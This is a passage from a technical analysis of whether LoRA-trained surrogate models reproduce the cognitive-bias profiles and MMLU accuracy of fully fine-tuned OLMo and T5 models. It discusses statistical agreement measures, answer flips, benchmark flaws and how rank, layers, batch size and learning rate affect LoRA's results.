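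A better way to describe the size of the errors comes from Bland and Altman, whose limits of agreement are the standard choice in medicine for comparing two measuring instruments. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* found them in 85% of the studies it reviewed. The formula is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences, and about 95% of differences should fall between the two limits. Subtracting the reference score from the surrogates' average gives these results:

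| Surrogates | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|
| OLMo on Tulu-2 (right data) | -0.34 to 0.31 |
| OLMo on Flan (wrong data) | -0.21 to 0.23 |
| T5 on Flan (right data) | -0.54 to 0.42 |
| T5 on Tulu-2 (wrong data) | -0.55 to 0.41 |

The method assumes that errors are about the same size for small and large scores. This isn't true for T5, so these limits are only approximate, but they are easier to interpret than a correlation of 0.49. Most of the scores lie between -0.2 and 0.2, while the surrogates' average for a given bias can be off by 0.3 for OLMo and 0.5 for T5.

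LoRA doesn't weaken biases in every model. The OLMo surrogates have more extreme biases than the model they stand in for: the standard deviation of the 32 scores is 0.14 for the reference model and about 0.21 for a typical surrogate trained on Tulu-2. For T5, it is 0.28 for the reference model and 0.17 for a typical surrogate.

### Does pretraining dominate, or are the surrogates too weak?

Itzhak and colleagues write on the project's web page that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" the bias pattern, which could explain why the wrong data passes the check. If so, training OLMo on almost any instruction data will bring out much the same profile, and a wrong-data control should match the reference model. A more worrying explanation is that instruction data does matter under full fine-tuning, but LoRA, the smaller Flan sample and the noise between seeds may have hidden its effect.

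The published scores give some support to the pretraining explanation. The T5 surrogates have correlations of only 0.37 and 0.38 with the OLMo reference model, compared with 0.49 and 0.67 for the surrogates built on OLMo. Against Flan-T5, the OLMo surrogates score 0.12 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.32 after training on Flan, compared with 0.49 for both groups of T5 surrogates. So comparing profiles has some power to detect the wrong pretrained model. But the two reference models have a correlation of 0.25 despite different pretraining and only partly overlapping instruction data, so some of the agreement in every comparison may come from biases that language models tend to share.

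To see whether the surrogates show any effect of the instruction data, one can ask whether swapping the dataset changes the average profile more than swapping seeds would. For T5, the squared distance between the two datasets' profiles is only 1.2 times what seed noise alone would produce. That is what one would expect if the instruction data had no effect, but also if the surrogates were too weak or too noisy to show one. For OLMo, the ratio is 2.7, so the dataset has a clear effect. The trouble is that training on the right data often moves the surrogates away from the reference model, as in these three cases, which are among the clearest:

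| Bias | OLMo reference (Tulu-2) | Surrogates on Tulu-2 | Surrogates on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment effect | -0.01 | -0.49, -0.49, -0.66 | -0.16, -0.27, 0.00 |
| Halo effect | 0.11 | 0.35, 0.22, 0.35 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.14 |
| Loss aversion | -0.02 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 | -0.07, -0.03, -0.16 |

The halo effect is letting one good trait influence the whole judgement, and loss aversion is giving losses more weight than equal gains. There are counterexamples, such as conservatism, the failure to update beliefs enough on new evidence, where the Tulu-2 surrogates are within 0.02 of the reference and the Flan surrogates are too high. But neither explanation predicts an endowment effect near -0.5 with all three seeds when the reference model has none. Training on Tulu-2 with LoRA seems to have had consistent effects that full fine-tuning on Tulu-2 did not have, although it is hard to be sure with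 a single reference run.

Research on related biases suggests that both pretraining and later training matter. Itzhak and colleagues report belief bias of 0.04 for OLMo before any tuning and -0.03 for T5, compared with -0.32 and 0.50 for the reference models. Any bias from pretraining was barely visible until instruction tuning brought it out. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found the same contrast when they added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. In four of five model families, the pretrained model switched from the right answer to the hinted one no more than 4% as often as the tuned model. They concluded that later training largely shapes this weakness.

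Three months later, two of the same researchers and a colleague from that team gave a different account in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They point out that most pretrained models can hardly answer questions in a chat format, so the models have few right answers to abandon when given a hint. In plain text, pretrained models often follow hints, and tuning reduced this in four of six models. The researchers also used LoRA to train a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model given supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of code instead had about the same effect.

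This is strong evidence that the wrong data can produce the right behaviour for a legitimate reason, at least for this kind of bias. It also resembles the T5 result, because the small LoRA models matched the larger run's behaviour but answered far fewer questions correctly without hints (48% to 54%, against 73%). But pretraining did not determine how strong the bias was. Meta's and the Tulu-3 project's tuned versions of the same pretrained Llama differed by 0.15 to 0.16 in how much a hint raised the probability of the hinted answer. Later training may matter more for other kinds of behaviour. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced the values expressed by Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models and found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes them.

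The six fully fine-tuned community models also group by pretraining, which is the best available answer to the worry that the surrogates are too weak. This result is less informative about the size of the instruction data's effect, because the two datasets compared overlap, with ShareGPT conversations making up about a third of Tulu-2. It also cannot explain why the OLMo surrogates trained on Tulu-2 differ from their own reference model. Explaining that would require fully fine-tuning OLMo on Flan and on Tulu-2, with several seeds each, and checking whether the resulting models differ in the same way as they do under LoRA.

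## What does equal MMLU accuracy show?

OLMo's fully fine-tuned reference model scores 47% on MMLU. A surrogate that matches this score can answer in the required format and still has much of the knowledge needed for the questions. If training had failed, or had badly damaged what the model learned in pretraining, the surrogate's score would have stayed near the base model's 28.6% or fallen towards the 25% expected from guessing.

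MMLU also measures this average precisely. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues propose a standard way of running such tests in *OLMES* (2024), and they count 14,042 questions in the test set, slightly fewer than the original paper reports. If these are a random sample of the questions MMLU might have asked, the standard error of a 47% score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{14042}} \approx 0.0042$$

or 0.4 points. For the difference between two models whose mistakes are unrelated, it is 0.6 points, so a difference of less than about 1.2 points could easily be chance. Models built on the same pretrained network tend to make many of the same mistakes, which makes the comparison more precise. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/14042}$. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared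 compressed models with their originals and found a typical $d$ of 14% on MMLU. At that level, the standard error is 0.3 points and a difference of 0.6 is detectable.

This precision applies only to the overall average. A subject with 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so two models with equal totals could differ considerably in law or chemistry without anyone noticing. The figures also exclude variation from the training seed and prompt wording. Gu and colleagues cap most of their other tests at 1,000 questions because they expect choices such as prompt format to affect scores more than extra questions would.

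### Same score, different answers

Two models that both score 47% may get exactly the same questions right. They may also have no correct answers in common, in which case exactly one of them is right on 94% of the questions and both are wrong on the other 6%. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one is right on

$$2 \times 0.47 \times 0.53 \approx 50\%$$

of the questions, or about 7,000 of them. Accuracy is the same in all three cases.

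Research on compression has found large differences of this kind. The usual method, quantization, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, and developers often defend it by showing that benchmark accuracy hardly changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared individual answers instead. Most of the methods they tested kept accuracy within one point of the original model's. But with one 4-bit method, between 8% and 16% of MMLU answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips.

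Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer that changes has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming correct. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less certain when they are wrong. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the chosen option's probability exceeded the runner-up's by an average of 0.72 when the answer was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often, which makes up for their low chance of becoming correct. The flip count excludes changes from one wrong option to another, which would raise the MMLU figures by 43%.

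Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may be enough, despite flips, if the model's eventual task closely resembles the benchmark. On other tasks, they found some signs of damage that didn't show up in accuracy. An 8-bit version of Llama 2-70B stayed within one point of the original on MMLU, but its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, fell from 7.43 to 7.06 out of 10. Some smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's grading, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

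Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of answers that flipped was 12%. In 145 comparisons, accuracy was identical before and after compression, but in half of those, at least 7.2% of answers flipped. Some comparisons covered only one MMLU subject, where exact ties are more likely by chance, but a tie on a small test is no better evidence that two models are alike.

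A surrogate comes from a different training run, so it probably differs from its reference model more than a compressed copy differs from the original. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared successive releases of two small models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question. Each model answered every question ten times, which let Cacioli separate lasting changes from random variation. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it reliably improved on 11.0% of questions and reliably declined on 10.3%. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5, with reliable changes on 28% of questions. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, although both improved overall. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many declines as Cacioli observed.

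Repeating full fine-tuning with the same recipe but a different random seed changes some of the model's answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and barely changed with the seed, but the answers of two runs typically differed on 5% of the questions. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68% and the answers of two runs differed on 21%. As with bias scores, a surrogate can't be expected to match its reference model more closely than a second full fine-tuning run would.

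Raw agreement is hard to interpret because accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) build on in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

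Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. An error consistency of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models are right on exactly the same questions. For two models at 47%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.50, so flips on 14% of questions give an error consistency of 0.72. Zhou and colleagues' repeated runs have an error consistency of about 0.8 on BoolQ and 0.5 on WiC.

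Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues propose a measure, CAPA, that compares the probabilities the two models assign to each option. They also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A surrogate may therefore agree with its reference model well above chance simply because both are competent, and its agreement is more informative if it exceeds that of a wrong-data control.

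A researcher also needs to know how much disagreement comes from the measurement itself. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests an unchanged model twice and subtracts the disagreement between the two tests from the disagreement between the original and trained models. This correction matters most when a model's answers are partly random. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise.

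Itzhak and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the models give the same answer to a question. They have released their models, so another researcher could easily compare the reference model's answers with those of the OLMo surrogates and of the OLMo models that reached 47% with the wrong data.

### Learning the format or gaining knowledge

Much of OLMo's rise from 28.6% to 47% may come from learning how to take the test rather than from gaining knowledge. Gu and colleagues use both the usual format, in which the model picks a letter, and a cloze format, in which the prompt leaves out the list of options. In the cloze format, the evaluator puts each answer after the question in turn and picks the one the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

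Gu and colleagues tracked a later version of OLMo-7B through pretraining. Its accuracy in the cloze format rose early, but its accuracy when answering by letter stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens into training. The model therefore had some of the knowledge well before it could use it to answer in the usual format.

The original OLMo-7B, the version Itzhak and colleagues studied, scores 40.5% in the cloze format without instruction tuning. That is 12 points above the 28.6% they report for it, or about two thirds of the gain they attribute to instruction tuning in their check. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and the cloze format has weaknesses (it cannot properly handle "none of the above"). But if 40.5% is the fairer starting point, a surrogate at 45% has recovered only 69% of the reference model's gain, rather than 89%.

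T5's base score of 23.0% is even less informative, because it is below chance and so reveals almost nothing about what T5 knew. A surrogate can close much of such a gap just by learning to respond with one of the answer letters, which it could learn from many different instruction datasets. This may be one reason why training OLMo on the wrong data lowered its score so little.

How the evaluator extracts answers can matter just as much. Singh rescored one model's responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a different rule for extracting the final answer, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A surrogate and its reference model therefore need the same prompts, examples and scoring code, or the comparison may measure differences in the evaluation rather than in the models.

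### When the base model already scores well

Gap recovery worked tolerably for OLMo because instruction tuning raised the score by 18 points. It becomes unstable when the gain is small. The formula can be written as

$$\text{gap recovery} = 1 - \frac{R - S}{R - B}$$

where $B$, $R$ and $S$ are again the accuracies of the base model, the reference model and the surrogate. The sampling error of $R - S$ is between 0.3 and 0.6 points, depending on how many mistakes the two models share, and the formula divides it by the gap. For a surrogate close to its reference model, this gives:

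| Gain from instruction tuning | Shortfall allowed at 85% | Standard error of gap recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 2.7 points | 2 to 3 percentage points |
| 5 points | 0.75 points | 6 to 12 percentage points |
| 2 points | 0.3 points | 16 to 30 percentage points |

If the gain is 2 points, requiring 85% recovery means detecting a shortfall of 0.3 points, which is no larger than the standard error even in the favourable case. Variation between seeds makes this harder. Itzhak and colleagues' three T5 models trained on Tulu-2 scored 48%, 46% and 47%. With a 2-point gain, that 2-point spread would change the measured gap recovery by 100 percentage points.

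Gap recovery stops making sense if instruction tuning lowers the MMLU score. Suppose the base model scores 65%, the reference model 64% and a badly damaged surrogate 60%. The surrogate's gap recovery is then 500%, so it passes by a wide margin.

Newer models are likely to gain little from instruction tuning because they start much higher. In Gu and colleagues' evaluation, Llama 3-8B scores 66.6% before instruction tuning and Mistral-7B scores 64.0%, both in the letter format. To gain as much as OLMo, Llama 3-8B would have to reach 85%, which is 5 points above the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. These models also have little left to learn about the format. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo's successor, gives MMLU results only in the letter format because all the relevant models do much better with it.

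For such models, the difference in accuracy, reported with its standard error, is easier to interpret than gap recovery. A surrogate that scores 1 point below its reference model has the same shortfall whether instruction tuning added 2 points or 20. An equivalence test makes explicit the separate decision about whether that shortfall is acceptable.

A small difference in accuracy is weaker evidence that a surrogate resembles the reference model when the base model already scores nearly as high. If the base model scores 65% and the reference model 67%, a surrogate that learned nothing would score only 2 points below the reference model. Matching accuracy then shows mainly that training didn't lower the surrogate's accuracy.

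### Mistakes in the answer key

Some MMLU questions have no correct answer, several correct answers or the wrong answer marked as correct. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of the test, or about 900 questions, is faulty. They base this on 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, which 14 experts checked. Virology is the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked, including one whose marked answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

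Gema and colleagues report that removing the faulty questions changes the ranking of models, but their virology example is weak evidence of how much those questions distort comparisons. The largest Llama 3.1 model moves from 16th on a leaderboard of more than 50 models to first among only ten, tied with three others. Only 43 virology questions remained after the check, so the gap between the best and worst of the ten, 93% against 86%, is about three questions.

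The faulty questions are a minor problem when comparing a surrogate and a reference model that both score around 47%. The same answer key grades both models, so most of the resulting error cancels in the difference between their scores. The faults matter more near the top of the scale, where a model that knew every answer could still lose several points. The best models now score close to this limit, so the faulty questions account for much of the remaining difference between them.

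High scores also limit how much two models can differ on the test. If two models both score 47%, the share of questions that only one of them gets right can be anywhere from 0% to 94%. If both score 90%, that share can be at most 20%, and it would be 18% if their mistakes were independent. Two unrelated models would then both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions, which could look like close similarity to anyone who didn't correct for chance.

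Gema and colleagues noticed that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones. They suggest that these models may have memorised the published answers. The surrogate and the reference model start from the same pretrained model, so both would keep answers it had memorised. This would raise their agreement for a reason unrelated to the fine-tuning.

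### Choosing and judging by the same score

Itzhak and colleagues used MMLU both to choose their training settings and to judge the surrogates. This circularity weakens the check in two ways.

Luck could turn a narrow failure into a pass. If a researcher tries eight equally good settings and keeps the one that scores highest, its score will be too high by about 1.4 standard errors on average. With independent errors of 0.4 points, that is 0.6 points, or 3 percentage points of gap recovery for OLMo. The effect in the actual study was probably smaller, because every setting was tested on the same questions and would have shared much of the same luck. The researchers also trained the final models with three seeds, and all three gave similar accuracy.

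The other weakness is that the search selects the setting with the highest MMLU score, which isn't necessarily the one most faithful to the reference model. If one setting gave OLMo 47% and another gave it 50%, the search would select the second, although the reference model scores 47%. The second would also pass the check, with a gap recovery of 116%. Among settings with nearly equal accuracy, the search might discard the one whose biases were closest to the reference model's because it scored half a point lower on MMLU. Itzhak and colleagues tried learning rates that differed by a factor of up to a thousand, so the settings may well have differed in more than accuracy.

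The researcher could remove most of the luck by choosing the settings with one half of the MMLU questions and judging the surrogate with the other, though this would raise the standard error of a score from 0.4 to 0.6 points. But both halves measure the same ability, so the second half can confirm only that the surrogate is as accurate as it seemed. Evidence about behaviour has to come from a measure that was used little or not at all in the search, such as the bias scores.

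## When does LoRA learn as much as full fine-tuning?

The OLMo surrogates scored 1 to 2 points below their reference model on MMLU, and the T5 surrogates scored 4 points below theirs. LoRA does not have to leave gaps this large. On instruction datasets of ordinary size, it can match full fine-tuning closely on both the training task and related benchmarks, although the resulting models may still differ in other ways. This requires a rank high enough for the data, LoRA corrections on the feed-forward layers, fairly small batches and a well-chosen learning rate, which is the hardest of these to get right.

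### An early disagreement

When Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, they reported that it matched or beat full fine-tuning, even at very low ranks and with corrections only in the attention layers. Their tasks included classifying pairs of sentences, turning questions into database queries and summarising chats. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, argued that some of these tasks are too easy for modern models to reveal a difference. They trained Llama 2-7B on programming and mathematics instead, using both instruction data and billions of tokens of raw text. They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that a program must solve well enough to pass automatic tests, and mathematics with GSM8K. These are the best scores they report:

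| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Raw mathematical text, 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Programming instructions, 73 million tokens | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics instructions, 103 million tokens | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA scored clearly below full fine-tuning at every rank when trained on raw text. On instruction data, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, but lower ranks did not always. After four passes through the programming instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning.

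Biderman and colleagues also trained Llama 2-7B on Tulu-2, the dataset behind OLMo's reference model. All their models, at every rank and after two, four or six passes through the data, scored between 49.1% and 50.9% on MMLU, with no improvement at higher ranks. On GSM8K, the best score did rise with rank, from 28.0% at rank 16 to 29.5% at rank 64 and 33.5% at rank 256, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning. A researcher who looked only at MMLU would therefore have seen no reason to prefer rank 256 to rank 16.

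Both papers' conclusions were correct for the tasks tested, but neither could be used to predict in general when LoRA would fall behind full fine-tuning. Later experiments have largely replaced them as a guide.

### Learning curves from rank 1 to rank 512

In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines looked for a general relationship between rank and the amount of data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. They used Tulu 3, a later instruction collection in the Tulu-2 series, and part of OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked reasoning.

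They tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. At each point in training, they plotted the lowest loss reached with any learning rate, so a poorly chosen rate could not make one method look worse.

They measured log loss, the negative average log-probability of the correct tokens. Log loss changes smoothly, whereas benchmark accuracy depends on which answers happen to change from wrong to right.

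The loss fell along nearly the same curve with high-rank LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Low-rank runs followed that curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. In a one-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did somewhat better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and somewhat worse on the other, which may be random variation.

Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to a lack of capacity. Early in training, even a low-rank correction can hold what the model is learning, so rank hardly matters, but it runs out of capacity as the model sees more examples. Baseten (2025), a company that trains and serves models for customers, saw the same pattern when training models to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks of 8 and above kept up.

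### How much rank does a dataset need?

Thinking Machines offers a rough way to estimate whether LoRA has enough capacity to learn a dataset. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical dataset contains at most about 1 bit of information per token for the model to memorise. LoRA should therefore have enough capacity if it trains at least half as many parameters as the dataset has tokens.

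The rule roughly fits Biderman and colleagues' results on raw code. If LoRA covers all the layers of Llama 2-7B, each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million trainable parameters, so rank 256 adds 640 million. By the rule, that is enough for about 1.3 billion tokens. In their experiment, full fine-tuning led rank 256 on HumanEval by 1 point after half a billion tokens, 3 points after 1 billion and 6 points after 4 billion.

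The rule fits their programming instructions less well. Rank 64 should have room for about 320 million tokens, over four times the size of that dataset, but it trailed full fine-tuning by 5 points on HumanEval after four passes. HumanEval is small enough for chance to explain part of this gap, but the scores rose with rank from the first pass onwards. A model doesn't need to memorise its training data to learn from it, so the rule should overestimate the necessary rank, but here it underestimated it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it cannot yet make accurate forecasts. A researcher can use the rule to reject a rank that is far too low, but should test a higher rank before concluding that the current one is enough.

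Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, needs much less capacity. With the common methods Thinking Machines tested, the reward for each attempt provides only about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA trains 3 million parameters in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in these experiments.

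### Layers and batch size

Hu and colleagues recommended applying LoRA to the attention layers, and many researchers followed them. Thinking Machines found that applying it only there makes the model learn more slowly, even from little data. The number of trainable parameters does not explain the difference. In Llama 3.1-8B, LoRA trains about 250 million parameters at rank 256 on the attention layers and about 240 million at rank 128 on the feed-forward layers, but the feed-forward version reached a lower loss. Adding LoRA to the attention layers as well did not improve the result further. Biderman and colleagues found much the same on programming instructions at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

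One possible explanation concerns how learning one token affects the model's predictions for others. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to all the weights. For a short stretch of fine-tuning, the effect of training on token $i$ on the prediction of token $j$ depends approximately on

$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j$$

This product sums contributions from every weight, so the layers with the most weights usually dominate it. In most language models, those are the feed-forward layers. If LoRA covers them, $K$ is close to its value under full fine-tuning, and the model should start to learn in much the same way. If LoRA covers only the attention layers, most of the sum is missing.

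Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts 3, Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. With batches of 32, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank during training. Raising the rank did not help with large batches, so the cause is probably LoRA's use of a product of two matrices to represent the weight update, rather than a lack of capacity. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a researcher can usually use small batches and avoid the problem with little downside.

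### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimated the ratio at 9.8 from 14 Llama and Qwen models trained on Tulu 3. The company has no satisfactory explanation for it. According to its theoretical argument, the ratio should equal the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a model 4096 wide with $\alpha = 32$, and should grow with the width, but in the experiments it stayed near 10.

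It is easier to explain why the best rate hardly depends on rank. LoRA's correction is a sum of $r$ parts, one for each column $b_i$ of $B$ and the matching row $a_i^\top$ of $A$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Every part starts with random numbers in $a_i$ and zeros in $b_i$, so after the first update every part has the same expected value. Dividing the sum by $r$ turns it into an average, and an average of 256 parts has the same expected value as an average of 16. The first update therefore changes the model by about the same amount at any rank. Later the ranks behave differently, but the best learning rate still changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) makes the same prediction from a more general theory, and in its experiments the best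 rates for different ranks were also typically within a factor of two of each other.

This works only if $\alpha$ stays fixed. Many researchers raise $\alpha$ along with the rank, which cancels the division by $r$. The first update then grows with the rank, so higher ranks need lower learning rates. Biderman and colleagues, who set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, had to halve the learning rate at rank 256 on both instruction datasets because training became unstable.

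The best learning rate for LoRA also depends on the length of the run. While $B$ is close to zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect on the product $BA$. As $B$ grows, the same change to $A$ has a larger effect, as though the learning rate were rising. Short runs end before $B$ has grown much, so they benefit from a higher rate. Thinking Machines' preliminary estimate for runs of under roughly 100 steps is about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate.

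Researchers also disagree about $\alpha$. Thinking Machines used 32 and could not find a better setting. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that LoRA needs high learning rates only because researchers set $\alpha$ too low. Its experiments also used Llama 3 models and the Tulu 3 and OpenThoughts datasets. At the learning rates typical of full fine-tuning, the best $\alpha$ was 256 or more, and raising $\alpha$ lowered the loss further than raising the learning rate could.

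$\alpha$ and the learning rate are not interchangeable. If a researcher multiplies $\alpha$ by eight and divides the learning rate by eight, the first update to the model stays the same, but $A$ moves away from its random starting values eight times more slowly, so the rest of the run differs. It isn't clear why one group benefited from this and the other did not. But the advice to use ten times the full fine-tuning rate assumes a particular $\alpha$, and a researcher who uses another value has to search for the learning rate again.

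### When tuning decides the result

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of how much the learning rate matters. They trained small models (400 million parameters) to classify users' prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds per method in each main comparison. They followed the usual advice and set LoRA's learning rate to ten times that of full fine-tuning. The main comparison used an encoder, a model that reads a whole text and assigns it a label.

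At these conventional rates, full fine-tuning was ahead by about 2 points. The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method, from one eighth to five times the conventional rate, and chose the best on separate validation data. When they repeated the comparison with the chosen rates, the lead disappeared:

| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning | 90% interval |
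|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.06 points | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Searched | 84.4% | 84.1% | -0.37 points | -0.75 to 0.00 |

Each score is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe prompts. Alderete and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 2 points as too small to matter. By that standard, the methods were equivalent in the second comparison, while the first was inconclusive.

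The best learning rate for each method was a quarter of the conventional one, so the tenfold ratio between LoRA's rate and full fine-tuning's was correct. But using the conventional rates lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At five times the conventional rates, LoRA fell to 68.0% and full fine-tuning to 83.2%. Because rates that were too high hurt LoRA much more, the poor choice of rate looked like a weakness of the method. LoRA's results also varied more across seeds at the conventional rate, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.7 at the searched rate.

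Part of the change in the table comes from full fine-tuning, which scored 0.56 points lower on the test data after the search. This doesn't affect the conclusion much, because full fine-tuning leads by only 0.2 points when comparing each method's better result.

The result covers one small encoder and one dataset. Full fine-tuning also led by 2.7 points in two comparisons using a decoder, the type of model that generates text, but the researchers did not search the decoder's learning rates in the same way. Halving LoRA's learning rate in one of these comparisons raised its score by 1.7 points, so tuning probably explains at least part of that lead too.

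What the model learns to write can matter as much. When Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA gained 4.0 points and matched full fine-tuning, even at the conventional learning rates. A fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain, so length alone does not explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from the poor learning rate used for the model without reasons. Still, a gap measured on one-word labels may be a poor guide to the gap on instruction data, where most answers are longer.

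Other experiments also found that LoRA's results depend heavily on the learning rate. When Biderman and colleagues trained for two passes through their instruction datasets, LoRA reached 90% of its best score at none of the other learning rates they tried, while full fine-tuning did so at two or three other rates. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that LoRA and its variants are more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that well-tuned ordinary LoRA matches or beats most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also found that ten versions of LoRA reach similar peak scores when each has a suitable learning rate, although one version needed a rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's.

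The result of a LoRA run with an untuned learning rate therefore mostly reflects how well that rate was chosen. If a surrogate trained this way falls short of its reference model, the researcher can't tell whether LoRA caused the gap. Borrowing the rate from a paper is unreliable, because the best value also depends on $\alpha$, the length of the run and sometimes the rank.

### A small gap that remains

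A much larger comparison found a slight but very consistent advantage for full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from Baseten's customers. Each run used 5,000 examples, and LoRA had rank 64 on all layers. After a search over learning rates, full fine-tuning's loss was at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 comparisons. But LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. The average gap in loss also narrowed with model size, from 0.008 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion.

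A higher rank would probably not have closed the gap. Rank 8 was worse than rank 64 by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, but rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats and in one case was slightly worse. O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate and $\alpha$ fixed while varying the rank, so tuning both at rank 128 might have improved the result a little more.

They put LoRA's best learning rate at about 33 times that of full fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the tenfold rule, but the true ratio in their setting could easily be 15 or 20. Neighbouring rates in their search differed by a factor of about three, so the nearest other ratios they could have found were about 10 and 100. Their runs were also short, at about 80 steps with batches of 64 and about 310 with batches of 16, and short runs favour higher rates.

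Both this study and *LoRA Without Regret* rely mainly on loss, and equal loss does not guarantee equally good answers. O'Neill and colleagues tested how loss relates to answer quality by having another model grade answers from 220 combinations of model, training settings and dataset. For a given model, dataset and training method, lower loss generally went with better grades, with rank correlations from -0.38 to -0.88. This pattern did not hold across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades. They did not test whether a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model with the same loss get the same grades. Alderete and colleagues did compare accuracy directly, but only for small models.

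### Did the OLMo and T5 surrogates meet the conditions?

Itzhak and colleagues chose sensible settings by these standards:

| Condition | Their settings | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough capacity | Ranks 64 to 512 | Yes for T5, probably for OLMo |
| LoRA on the feed-forward layers | Attention and feed-forward layers | Yes |
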